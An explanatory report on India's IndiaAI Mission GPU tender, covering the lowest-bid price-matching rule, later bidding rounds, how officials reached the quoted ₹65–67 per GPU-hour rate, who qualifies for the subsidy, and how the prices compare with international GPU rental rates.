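# IndiaAI's lowest-bid price-matching rule and the ₹65–67 GPU-hour rate

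## How the tender sets one price for each type of GPU

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's artificial intelligence programme, on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million, so about ₹104 billion). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it through its IndiaAI division. Agrawal (2025), in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs*, reports that ₹4,563 crore of the budget, or 44%, is for computing power over five years. The mission set out to use that money to give startups, universities, small companies and public agencies access to at least 10,000 GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models.

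Private cloud companies own most of these GPUs. They bid in a tender for the right to sell to the mission's users, and a company that wants to offer a given type of GPU has to accept the lowest price bid for it. The mission then pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. Officials put the resulting average at ₹65–67 per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour).

### Why the government turned to private providers

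When the tender opened in August 2024, renting a GPU in India was estimated to cost twice as much as in countries with large stocks of the chips, according to NDTV. The government chose a public-private partnership instead of building its own data centre. Kumar (2024), in *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy*, described this as a break with past practice, in which the state had carried out such capital-heavy national projects alone.

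Another option was to pay companies part of the cost of building computing capacity, known in India as viability gap funding. MeitY preferred to procure capacity in bulk so that newcomers could compete with established firms and the machines would stay busy, according to *Government accelerates IndiaAI GPU access portal as DeepSeek challenges AI compute norms* (2025), an article in Organiser, a weekly sympathetic to the government. The early rounds were not quite bulk procurement, however, because admission to the list of approved providers, which officials call empanelment, allows a company to sell to IndiaAI users but guarantees it no orders.

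Speed was probably another reason to use companies' GPUs, since no new state facility could have supplied as many so soon. By mid-February 2025 companies had agreed to supply about 14,000 GPUs at the lowest prices, and Agrawal reports that more than 10,000 of these were already available at Yotta Data Services, E2E Networks, Tata Communications and resellers of Amazon's cloud.

### From the request to the letters of intent

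IndiaAI published its request for empanelment, *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024), on 16 August 2024. It required separate technical and financial proposals and set the contract at 36 months. As first issued, the terms required each company to offer 1,000 compute units within six months of signing, each capable of at least 15 trillion calculations per second. That minimum is low for a modern AI chip, so a wide range of hardware qualified, including Amazon's own processors.

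More than 50 providers attended the August meeting for prospective bidders, according to IndiaAI's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*. IndiaAI then issued corrections to the tender and moved the deadline to 28 November. Nineteen companies bid.

The rest of the timetable comes mainly from MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Thirteen of the 19 companies passed the first check and presented their proposals to a technical committee, which found ten qualified. IndiaAI opened those ten companies' financial bids on 22 January 2025, and MeitY published the lowest bids in that release on 30 January. Indian procurement officials label the lowest bid L1, the next lowest L2, and so on.

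Letters of intent sent on 7 February invited each company to match the L1 price wherever its own bid had been higher. CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders* (2025) gives the deadline as 12 February, while Agrawal, writing after the deadline had passed, gives it as 14 February. On either date, the companies had about two weeks from seeing their rivals' prices to deciding whether to match them.

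### The matching rule and the queue for orders

Companies bid by category, which is one chip model in one configuration, such as a single Nvidia H100 or a server with eight of them. MeitY published L1 prices for 30 categories in the first round. Each category had an on-demand price, with no commitment, and separate prices for rentals of one, six and twelve months. The lowest bidder could change with the length of rental. For a single AMD MI300X, Jio Platforms was cheapest on demand, at ₹210.28 an hour, while CtrlS Datacenters was cheapest over twelve months, at ₹185.

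MeitY states that the lowest (L1) bidder in each category joins the list first, and that all other bidders "will be eligible for empanelment if they agree to match the L1 bid". A company can therefore match the lowest bid in one category and decline to in another. If it declines, it cannot offer that configuration to IndiaAI users, but it keeps its place on the list for the others.

Once several companies have accepted the same price, price can no longer decide who gets the work. According to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*, every request goes to the L1 bidder until its capacity runs out. Requests then go to the companies ranked L2 to L5, which take turns until all of them are full. Kumar (2025), in *India’s AI Ambitions Gain Traction as MeitY Awards Tender*, describes requests moving down to the next lowest bidder and doesn't mention turns. In both versions,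 the ranking has to come from the original bids.

For example, E2E Networks bid ₹170 an hour for on-demand use of a single H100 SXM, the version of Nvidia's chip that mounts directly on the server board. The list price in MeitY's table was ₹480. Any company that wanted to offer that configuration on demand then had to charge ₹170. E2E's hourly prices for reserved use were ₹149 for one month, ₹139 for six months and ₹130 for twelve.

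E2E had only 700 H100s to offer. "So, as soon as E2E exhausts their 700 committed H100 GPUs," Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told CIO Insider, Yotta could offer the next 8,192. A company with 700 chips had in effect set the price for a rival with nearly twelve times as many. Yotta was the lowest bidder for no GPU category at all, and it still came out of the round as the largest supplier, with 9,216 GPUs. (Communications Today lists Yotta as L1 in several categories. MeitY's tables show it as L1 only for a type of data storage.)

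The rule gives small and large providers different incentives. A small provider loses little by bidding very low, because the low price applies to few chips and brings in the first orders. A large provider has little reason to bid low, since it can match the lowest bid later and wait for the small provider to fill up, but it cannot charge more than that bid.

### Later rounds and the ceiling on bids

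The first L1 prices also cap later bids. The request for empanelment provides for a new round each quarter, in which companies submit a financial proposal "which can be same or lower than the existing L1 rates", according to Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. In MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to parliament, the minister of state said the aim was to keep pace with changes in technology and market prices. Under the clause, the L1 price can fall if a chip's market price falls, but it can't rise above the existing L1 price if the market price goes up.

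IndiaAI opened the second round on 21 February 2025, with bids due by 30 April. Seven companies qualified. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), the government's announcement of 30 May, lists their prices. A selection of the on-demand prices shows that the companies bid in several different ways.

| Category | Round one, ₹ per hour | Round two, ₹ per hour | Change |
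|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM, one GPU | 170.00 (E2E) | 153.00 (Cyfuture) | −10% |
| AMD MI325X, one GPU | 188.00 (NxtGen) | 169.20 (Cyfuture) | −10% |
| Nvidia L40S, one GPU | 75.00 (NxtGen) | 67.50 (Cyfuture) | −10% |
| Intel Gaudi 2, one chip | 64.00 (NxtGen) | 57.60 (Cyfuture) | −10% |
| AMD MI300X, one GPU | 210.28 (Jio) | 168.22 (Cyfuture) | −20% |
| AWS Inferentia2, smallest unit | 83.25 (Locuz) | 79.60 (Vensysco) | −4% |
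| Nvidia H200 SXM, one GPU | 140.00 (NxtGen) | 140.00 (Netmagic) | none |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe, eight GPUs | 9,966.09 (Locuz) | 2,008.00 (Vensysco) | −80% |
| Nvidia H100 NVL, one GPU | 140.00 (NxtGen) | 168.74 (Netmagic) | +21% |

Twenty-five categories have an on-demand price in both rounds. In eight of them the price fell by exactly 10%, and Cyfuture India made all eight winning bids. Cyfuture had also bid in the first round but did not reach the final ten. No rule required a 10% cut, since Netmagic won without cutting the price and Vensysco won with cuts of about 4%. Cyfuture seems to have multiplied the published prices by 0.9, or by 0.8 for the MI300X.

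Vensysco also worked from the list. It bid ₹2,008 for eight H100 PCIe cards, or ₹251 each, one rupee less than CtrlS had bid for a single card in round one. The 80% drop in that category mostly corrects a first-round price of about ₹1,246 per GPU, which stood only because nobody bid lower for the eight-card server.

First-round bidders had to guess what their rivals would charge, so they would naturally have started from their own costs, while second-round bidders could start from the earlier prices. Cyfuture's costs are unlikely to have been exactly 10% below the old price for chips as different as an Intel Gaudi 2 and an Nvidia H100, so the ₹153 is weak evidence of what an H100 costs to run. Cyfuture also hadn't tested the price at scale. Around the middle of 2025, it had installed 4% of its GPUs and was still procuring the rest.

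Netmagic bid more than twice as much per GPU where the first round had set no ceiling. It bid ₹140 an hour for one H200 SXM and ₹1,125 for eight, matching the first-round L1 prices. The first round had produced no price for servers with two or four of the same chip, and Netmagic won those at ₹679.74 and ₹1,360.18, or about ₹340 per GPU. At these prices, a user would pay more per hour for four H200s than for eight.

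This also helps explain the one price that rose. A single H100 NVL, a version of the chip on a plug-in card, went from ₹140 to ₹168.74, even though the rule requires each new price to be the same or lower. The government gave no reason. Netmagic's on-demand bid works out at ₹168.74 per GPU in every server size, so this looks like its standard rate. Its one-month rate is ₹147.22 per GPU for two, four or eight GPUs, but exactly ₹135 for one, which was the old L1 price. The most likely explanation is that somebody lowered the one-month figure to the ceiling and overlooked the on-demand figure beside it. In that case ₹140 would still be in force, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) does give the L1 price of an H100 after three rounds as around ₹140.

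ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* reports that the third round brought minor adjustments to the L1 prices, and that IndiaAI then asked companies from the earlier rounds to match the new prices. A provider's price can therefore fall during its 36-month term if another company later bids lower.

In the fourth round, the price fell for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip that no company had offered in round one. Yotta had set the chip's first L1 price in round two, at ₹323 an hour. TelecomLive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* reports that the price fell to ₹290.70 for one GPU and from ₹2,584 to ₹2,325.60 for eight, again exactly 10%, and that some qualified bidders doubted such prices could last. Other prices have not changed for long periods. In October 2026, an official explaining the scheme to Business Standard used the second-round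 prices of ₹168 for the MI300X and ₹57 for the Gaudi 2.

### What matching did to supply

The ten companies in the first round offered 18,693 GPUs. Agrawal reports that by the February deadline they had met the L1 price for about 14,000 of them, and in March MeitY told parliament that 14,517 were available at L1 rates. The companies had therefore not accepted the lowest price for the other 4,176, or 22% of the offer.

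They may not have refused outright. Yotta was seeking clarifications in February and intended to match the L1 prices on some models, according to CIO Insider. Locuz's founder, Uttam Mazumdar, said the company might consider other models later but preferred to promote its Amazon chips for now. When the government announced the second-round results on 30 May, the Press Information Bureau put the number of GPUs already on the list at 18,417, which was 3,900 more than in March and only 276 short of the original offer. Officials did not explain the increase. The simplest explanation is that bidders accepted the L1 prices late, since the second-round GPUs were counted separately. If so, the matching rule delayed some supply in the first round but drove away very little.

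The second round added 15,916 GPUs, for a total of 34,333. Companies had proposed about 18,000, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, and IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, had expected about 15,000 to remain at the end. Round three raised the total to 38,183 by adding 3,850 from companies already on the list: 1,300 H100s from Locuz, 50 of Google's Trillium processors from Ishan Infotech, and 2,500 chips of three kinds from Sify.

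ICAI wrongly calls this total deployed hardware. It counts the GPUs that companies have committed to supply at L1 prices. Around mid-2025, when the total was 34,333, they had installed just over 17,300. Providers can receive work only after they have installed the chips and connected them to the mission's online portal. By late April 2025, only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had done both.

Companies have kept bidding anyway. Nine qualified for the fourth round, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*, and Yotta alone proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. By August 2026 the government had 15 providers on its list and had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Unlike the earlier rounds, the latest one, for another 10,000 GPUs, commits the government to buying five years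 of GPU time from the winners.

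## How to get from the lowest bids to ₹65–67 an hour

Applying the 40% subsidy to the official average price gives about ₹69.50 an hour, a little above the ₹65–67 that ministers quote. Officials have not published a calculation that explains the difference. The second-round price cuts could account for ₹65, but there is no good explanation for ₹67. At on-demand rates, most of the chips on offer cost users more than ₹67 an hour.

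### The official averages

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw gave the first averages when the first-round prices came out at the end of January 2025. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* put the average at ₹115.85 per GPU-hour overall and about ₹150 for high-end chips, and reported that users would pay less than ₹100 after a 40% subsidy. The minister repeated both averages on 7 February in an answer to parliament, MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). The answer gave the ₹150 average for "higher precision" GPUs, which it did not define. These made up 15,120 of the 18,693 GPUs that companies had offered. Most must have been Nvidia H100s and H200s, since Business Standard counts 14,376 of them in the first round.

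Both averages are L1 prices, before any subsidy. A 40% subsidy reduces ₹115.85 to ₹69.51 and ₹150 to ₹90. For users to pay ₹65–67 after the same subsidy, the average L1 price would have to be about ₹108.30–111.70.

### When the lower figures appeared

Shortly before the mission's online portal opened, a backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau still gave the subsidised rate as ₹100 an hour. Vaishnaw gave the ₹67 figure at the launch on 6 March 2025 and called it historically low, according to Upstox's *AI Compute portal launched* (2025). Two weeks later, MeitY told parliament that the average L1 rate was ₹115 and that the government would cover 40% of an eligible user's compute cost. At that average rate, the user would pay ₹69 an hour.

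By July 2025 the average was about ₹65 an hour and the rate for an H100 was ₹92, according to a reply by Vaishnaw in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament (Lokmat Times, 2025). Officials have continued to cite ₹65 since then, although the number of GPUs has grown. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, used it in March 2026 for a pool of 38,231 GPUs (IANS, 2026). None of these statements included a calculation of the average.

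### What ₹115.85 is an average of

MeitY's first-round table, which the Press Information Bureau also published, has 15 single-chip categories. The simple average of their prices depends heavily on rental length.

| Length of rental | Mean L1 price, ₹ per hour | After 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | 143.88 | 86.33 |
| One month | 126.76 | 76.06 |
| Six months | 118.85 | 71.31 |
| Twelve months | 102.79 | 61.67 |

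None of these equals ₹115.85. The closest simple match is the mean of the three reserved terms, ₹116.13, so officials may have started from reserved prices. But a near match is weak evidence for any one combination, because there are many ways to choose the chips and terms, and others come just as close. For example, the mean of all four terms without the H100 PCIe card is ₹116.15.

Officials cannot have weighted both averages by the number of GPUs. If they had, the 15,120 higher-precision chips at ₹150 would bring the overall average to ₹121 even if the other 3,573 chips were free.

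In the February answer, MeitY put the average discount from market prices at 42% for all GPUs. The first-round table lists 120 discounts (30 categories at four rental lengths), with a plain mean of 42.4%. Officials therefore seem to have averaged the rows of the table, which gives one of Amazon's chips the same weight as an H100, however many of each the companies offered. They can't have averaged the prices in exactly the same way, because many rows give the price of a whole server. The weights behind ₹115.85 remain unpublished.

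### Possible reasons for ₹67 and ₹65

Later price cuts cannot explain ₹67. Vaishnaw gave that figure eight weeks before the deadline for second-round bids, and MeitY's average was still ₹115 two weeks after the launch.

The second-round prices, which the Press Information Bureau published in May 2025, may explain ₹65. They lower the mean of the same 15 categories by about 6%, both on demand and for one month. A 6% cut takes ₹115.85 to about ₹108.90, and the user's share of that is ₹65.34. The H100 price in Vaishnaw's July reply also fits the second-round prices. Forty percent off the second-round price of ₹153 is ₹91.80, which rounds to the ₹92 in the reply, while the first-round price of ₹170 would have given ₹102. So when officials first used ₹65, they were already working from second-round prices and the full subsidy.

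This explanation leaves out the categories that were new in the second round, including Nvidia's B200 at ₹323, which would raise a simple average. It also conflicts with a Business Standard report from October 2026, which still put the average L1 price after three rounds at nearly ₹115. That would mean a subsidised rate of ₹69, though the ₹115 figure may just be the first-round average repeated.

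The mix of chips doesn't explain the ₹65–67 rate, because most of the pool is expensive hardware. IndiaAI's undated list of approved capacity has 45,081 chips, including 16,496 H100s, 8,192 B200s and 7,916 H200s. Weighting the latest on-demand prices for single chips by these counts gives an average of about ₹148 per GPU-hour, or ₹89 after the subsidy. Both figures are too low because they count 5,548 Google processors, which have no published price, as free.

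Prices for long rentals could produce a figure near ₹67. The mean of the six-month and twelve-month prices in the first round is ₹110.82, or ₹66.49 after the subsidy. But Vaishnaw did not mention a minimum rental period when he gave the ₹67 figure, and a startup that wanted a GPU for a few days could not have got those prices.

A simple mistake would also produce the number. Taking 42% off ₹115.85 instead of 40% gives ₹67.19. The 42% is the average discount from market prices, which the L1 prices already include, so subtracting it would count it twice. There is no direct evidence that anyone did this, and the match may well be a coincidence.

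### What each chip costs

Users pay the price of the chip they use, so the average is of little use for planning. The table below lists on-demand prices as of 13 March 2026 from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide to choosing hardware. It also includes the price of a single H100 from the second-round results and the B200's new price from April, which TelecomLive reported.

| Chip | One GPU, ₹ per hour | After 40% subsidy | Per GPU in a set of eight, before subsidy |
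|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 44.86 | 26.92 | 63.49 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57.60 | 34.56 | 57.60 |
| Nvidia L40S | 67.50 | 40.50 | 67.50 |
| Nvidia A100 80GB | 135.90 | 81.54 | 135.90 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 84.00 | 140.63 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153.00 | 91.80 | 153.00 |
| AMD MI300X | 168.22 | 100.93 | 177.07 |
| Nvidia B200, March 2026 | 323.00 | 193.80 | 323.00 |
| Nvidia B200, April 2026 | 290.70 | 174.42 | 290.70 |

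Only the L4, the Gaudi 2 and the L40S cost the user less than ₹65 an hour on demand. Together with Amazon's Inferentia2, whose smallest unit also costs less than that, they make up 10% of the chips on IndiaAI's list. A government text published by the Press Information Bureau in February 2026 describes "38,000 plus high-end GPUs" as available at ₹65 an hour. That is wrong for the pool as a whole, though some high-end chips do cost less than ₹65 on a long rental. In the first round, an H200 SXM rented for twelve months was priced at ₹100 an hour, or ₹60 after the subsidy.

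Separate bidding for each configuration still produces odd prices. By March 2026, the hourly price of an H200 SXM in sets of two and four had fallen to ₹255 per GPU, but in a set of eight it was about ₹141. Renting eight GPUs therefore cost ₹105 an hour more in total than renting four.

The A100 has a similar problem. Eight 40GB A100s cost ₹3,175.66 an hour, nearly three times the ₹1,087.20 for eight 80GB ones, which have twice the memory. Vensysco set the price for the 40GB server in the second round and Cyfuture set it for the 80GB one. Among H100s, the eight-GPU PCIe server costs 64% more than the eight-GPU SXM server, although IndiaAI recommends the SXM server for training foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses) and the PCIe server for running small ones.

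Users should check every configuration of a chip before applying. The oddities are also a reason to distrust any average over categories, since a category with one expensive bid can count as much as one with several cheap bids.

### Who gets the subsidy

The portal is open to startups, small companies, students, researchers and public bodies, but each group has its own conditions. For example, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a startup needs official recognition and some experience with AI. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent citation record.

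After the portal verifies them, users submit an application that includes a project proposal, a draft bill and a request for the subsidy. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours and sends larger ones to a committee. Users can apply from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its list on the 10th of the next month, so the wait ranges from about two weeks to nearly six. An approval lapses if the user does not start within 30 days.

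Five thousand GPU-hours is enough to run an eight-GPU server continuously for 26 days. Most of the computing goes to bigger projects. By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. That averages about 39,300 hours per project, nearly eight times the 5,000-hour limit for automatic approval. The Takshashila Institution argues that the scheme has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one, because a limited supply of cheap computing requires vetting.

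The size of the subsidy is somewhat uncertain. MeitY announced in January 2025 that the mission would bear "upto 40%" of costs, and the portal's guidance doesn't explain when a user would get less. Singh's *India's AI compute race* quotes a consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who put the support at 40–60% of compute costs, though no official figure for ordinary users is as high as 60%.

Companies that build foundation models may get a much larger subsidy. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, citing an unnamed source quoted by Moneycontrol, reports that the government pays all of their computing costs for core model development. The subsidy is still 40% for running the finished models and building applications.

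The article's figures for Sarvam, the first company the government selected, don't fit this. Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from Yotta and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of the ₹246.71 crore project cost. That project cost is very close to the price of renting 4,096 H100s for 180 days at ₹139 per GPU-hour, the first-round L1 price for a six-month rental. On those figures, Sarvam would pay about ₹83 per GPU-hour after the subsidy.

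The government may be covering the other 60% in return for shares. It is set to take 1–2% of Sarvam through convertible instruments linked to the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, in a funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. The unsubsidised part of Sarvam's bill is ₹148 crore, or about $17 million at early-2025 exchange rates. That would buy roughly 1% at that valuation, which is within the reported range, but neither article makes the connection. If the connection is right, the term "100% subsidy" is misleading, because part of the support is an investment.

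Fuller support for a few model builders would also lower the average price users pay. But it can't explain the ₹67 figure, because the government selected Sarvam seven weeks after Vaishnaw first gave it.

### A worked bill

Suppose a startup wants to adapt an existing language model and needs eight H100 SXM GPUs for 500 hours, or about three weeks. That is 4,000 GPU-hours, so approval is automatic. The eight-GPU server costs ₹1,224 an hour, so the full bill is ₹612,000. With the maximum subsidy, the government pays ₹244,800 and the startup pays the provider ₹367,200.

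A founder who budgeted ₹65 per GPU-hour for the job would have expected to pay ₹260,000. The actual bill is 41% higher, even though the startup received the full subsidy and the lowest listed price for that chip.

Reserving the server for a month would lower the price to ₹1,072.80 an hour, but if the startup has to pay for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, the bill before subsidy would rise to ₹772,416. The reservation would save money only if the startup used the server for more than about 631 hours. It would also total 5,760 GPU-hours, so the application would go to the committee.

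Other charges are small by comparison. Ten terabytes of fast storage would add about ₹12,000 a month before any subsidy, at the first-round L1 price of ₹1.20 per gigabyte. The L1 price for moving data in or out is zero.

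## How to test the claim that the rate is among the world's lowest

IndiaAI's price for an H100 is about half the usual international price before the subsidy, and eligible users pay about a third of the international price after it. But some small cloud providers charge less than the L1 price without any subsidy. The official comparison also sets an average across many kinds of chip against a global price typical of the H100.

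### The official yardstick

Since the first-round results, officials have used a global price of $2.50–3 per GPU-hour, but they have compared it with different Indian prices. In January 2025 Vaishnaw compared it with the average L1 price of ₹115.85 and called the bids "phenomenally competitive", according to Outlook Business. A Press Information Bureau backgrounder published before the portal opened used ₹100, which included the subsidy. The bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) gave ₹65 and called it "nearly one third of the global average cost". S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, has described the Indian price as both nearly one-third and roughly one-fourth of the global one, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. Officials did not name the chip behind the global price or give a source for it in any of these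 comparisons.

The price used for comparison is close to what an H100 costs to rent, while the ₹65–67 average also covers much cheaper chips, such as the L4. A fair comparison has to use prices for the same chip.

The comparison also has to use the same rental length, because providers charge less for a commitment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it keeps separate price indices for terms from on-demand to five years. Commercial prices should be compared with the L1 price, which the provider receives, rather than the subsidised price, which the user pays.

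The rupee has weakened against the dollar. In January 2025, Outlook Business converted $3 to ₹259, or about ₹86 to the dollar. By July 2026, the conversions in Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) implied a rate of about ₹97. That change alone makes a fixed rupee price 11% cheaper in dollars.

Finally, some prices include more than others. For example, Tata Communications, one of IndiaAI's providers, charges its ordinary customers separately for storage, load balancing and firewalls. IndiaAI users also pay separately for storage, but the L1 price for moving data is zero.

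### H100 and H200 prices in 2026

Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour and the H200 at $4.56 on 7 September 2026, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H100 price had risen 22% in a month as companies that could not get newer chips turned to older ones.

Other measures give somewhat different figures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two from mid-October. An index of completed H100 rentals at specialist GPU clouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for 28 November of $2.95 for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200, but does not name the index.

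IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's price for a server with eight H100s as $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per GPU. It lists H100s at $1.38–1.49 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds. In India, Tata Communications' *Vayu AI Cloud GPU as a Service Price List* (2026) gives commercial prices of ₹3,905 an hour for eight H100s and ₹4,247 for eight H200s.

The table compares these with IndiaAI's latest published on-demand prices for single SXM chips. All conversions use the July 2026 rate of ₹97 to the dollar, so the figures for other months are approximate.

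| Price per GPU-hour | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI, after 40% subsidy | ₹92 ($0.95) | ₹84 ($0.87) |
| Cheapest small clouds, July | ₹134–145 ($1.38–1.49) | – |
| IndiaAI L1 price | ₹153 ($1.58) | ₹140 ($1.44) |
| Specialist clouds, completed rentals, October | ₹266 ($2.74) | – |
| Implied price, November | ₹286 ($2.95) | ₹667 ($6.88) |
| Ornn, September | ₹318 ($3.28) | ₹442 ($4.56) |
| Median advertised price, October | ₹342 ($3.53) | – |
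| Tata Communications, eight-GPU server | ₹488 ($5.03) | ₹531 ($5.47) |
| Google Cloud, eight-GPU server, July | ₹1,073 ($11.06) | – |

The H100's L1 price is 42% below the October index of completed rentals and 55% below the median advertised price. These gaps are the best evidence for the official claim because they do not depend on the subsidy. After the subsidy, the user pays ₹92, which is 35% of the October index price. "Nearly one third" is therefore about right for an H100, but based on the ₹92 price rather than ₹65.

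The H200 is an even better bargain, with an L1 price 68% below Ornn's September price. In Ornn's data, the H200 rented for 39% more than the H100, but IndiaAI users pay less for the H200 than for the H100.

The advantage has grown since the tender began. In January 2025 the H100's L1 price of ₹170 was about $1.97, 21–34% below the official yardstick. The dollar equivalent has since fallen by about 20%, roughly half from the second-round price cut and half from the weaker rupee. International prices rose in 2026, but the ceiling on bids keeps the L1 price from rising with them.

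The L1 price is not the lowest in the world. In July, the cheapest small cloud providers charged 6–13% less for an H100 without a government subsidy. They may have raised their prices since, given the jump in August and September.

For some other chips, even the subsidised price is not the lowest. An AMD MI300X costs an IndiaAI user about ₹101 ($1.04) an hour. On 3 December 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed one at $0.50 on the community cloud of RunPod, an American company. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists L4s from $0.135, about half the ₹27 ($0.28) that an IndiaAI user pays, though its prices include spot capacity, which a provider can take back at short notice. The cheapest listing on such sites may be a single machine, which would suit a student running an experiment but not a company that needs hundreds of connected GPUs for months.

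Google charges seven times the L1 price, but for a different service. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer at Judge Group India, told Singh that global cloud companies combine computing with developer tools, managed services and technical support, and that cheap hardware alone can't compete with them. Specialist clouds are a closer match for what IndiaAI's providers sell.

The saving is larger when compared with prices inside India. The L1 price for an H100 is 69% below Tata's on-demand price. With a one-year commitment, Tata's price falls to ₹374 per GPU, but the twelve-month L1 price in the first round was ₹130, which is still 65% lower. Tata is only one provider, and large customers may negotiate discounts. Still, its H100 price is higher than every international price in the table except Google's, which suggests that a startup buying in India without the mission would pay much more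 than one buying abroad.

IndiaAI users also benefit from paying in rupees. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that the scheme gave researchers a viable alternative to cloud services priced in dollars. A $1,000 cloud bill rose from about ₹86,000 in January 2025 to about ₹97,000 in July 2026, an increase that IndiaAI users did not face.

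Officials don't treat the L1 price as a normal commercial price. In October 2026 one official told Business Standard that providers could not sell to foreign customers at L1 prices because the government subsidises those prices. This is not quite right, because the subsidy lowers the user's bill rather than the L1 price.

### The tender's "market price" column

MeitY also measures cheapness by the discount from market prices. Its answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, gives an average discount of 42%, and 47% for higher-precision GPUs. The first-round table doesn't show whose market prices these are, and some are hard to believe.

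The H100 SXM is the clearest case. The Press Information Bureau copy of the table lists a market price of ₹480 an hour for one chip and ₹11,208.48 an hour for a server with eight, or ₹1,401 per chip. The L1 price is ₹170 per chip in both cases, so the discount is 65% for one chip and 88% for eight.

Tata's price list suggests that ₹480 is a realistic hourly price for an H100 and that ₹1,401 is too high. Tata charges ₹488 per chip for an eight-H100 server, and even Google charges less than ₹1,401. MeitY's own table gives a market price of ₹796 per chip for eight H200s, which are newer than the H100.

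The same ₹11,208.48 appears again as the market price of eight H100 PCIe cards. Locuz won that category with a bid of ₹9,966.09, an 11% discount. But a single PCIe card has a market price of ₹378. At that price, eight cards would cost ₹3,024, and Locuz's winning bid would be more than three times as much.

Other market prices may not be independent of the bids. For the single H100 PCIe card, the eight-GPU MI300X server and the eight-GPU L4 server, the market price is 1.5 times the L1 price at every rental length, so the discount is always 33.33%. Either the bidders took exactly a third off their own list prices, or somebody calculated the market price from the bid. In both cases, the discount doesn't show how the L1 price compares with what other companies charge.

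The effect on the 42% average is less obvious than the H100 example suggests. Using ₹480 per chip for the eight-GPU SXM server lowers the plain average of the table's 120 discounts by less than one percentage point. Also pricing the PCIe server at eight times the single-card price lowers the average to about 32%. One uncompetitive bid accounts for nearly all of that drop.

Locuz's bids also pull down the official average discount of 42%. The company won ten of the 30 categories, mostly for Amazon's chips, and its discounts average 14%, compared with 56% in the other 20 categories. The 42% figure therefore understates the discount on many Nvidia chips and overstates it on most of Amazon's. It also can't support a claim about world prices, because the table doesn't show that its market prices come from outside India.

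### Who can get these prices

Unlike an ordinary cloud customer, an IndiaAI user has to qualify and then wait for approval, which can take nearly six weeks for a large project. A company that doesn't qualify has to pay commercial rates. Subbarao warned that allocating GPUs first come, first served could favour institutions that already have staff to write proposals.

Some startups already pay less than ₹65 per GPU-hour. Venture-backed companies often receive free credits from cloud providers. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Rahul Agarwalla, managing partner at SenseAI Ventures, said that affordability is therefore not a problem for them in the first year. Founders and investors in the article describe access as the bigger problem and report waits of three or four months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating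 officer of the payments company Juspay, said suppliers had promised GPUs in three to six months and that the company would spend more on them if it could.

These waits are for GPUs that companies try to get for themselves, so they are not evidence of queues at IndiaAI. An official had said two weeks earlier that demand for GPUs in India was too low. Both accounts could be true if the companies that most want GPUs don't qualify for the scheme, or if providers have been slow to install what they promised. Outlook Respawn reports installation delays at Jio and CtrlS.

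Users who get access may not keep it long enough. Abhijeet Kate, the consultant who estimated the subsidy at 40–60%, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting existing models. The limit can't apply to every rental, since the tender lists prices for rentals of up to twelve months, and Outlook Respawn describes it as affecting some model adaptation work. Where the limit applies, a 500-hour job would need three consecutive leases.

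Short leases are also a problem for companies that run finished models for customers (inference). Kate said more than 60% of startups requesting access want GPUs for this. These companies often promise customers a fixed price for a long period, so they need to know that they will still have the GPUs, and at what price.

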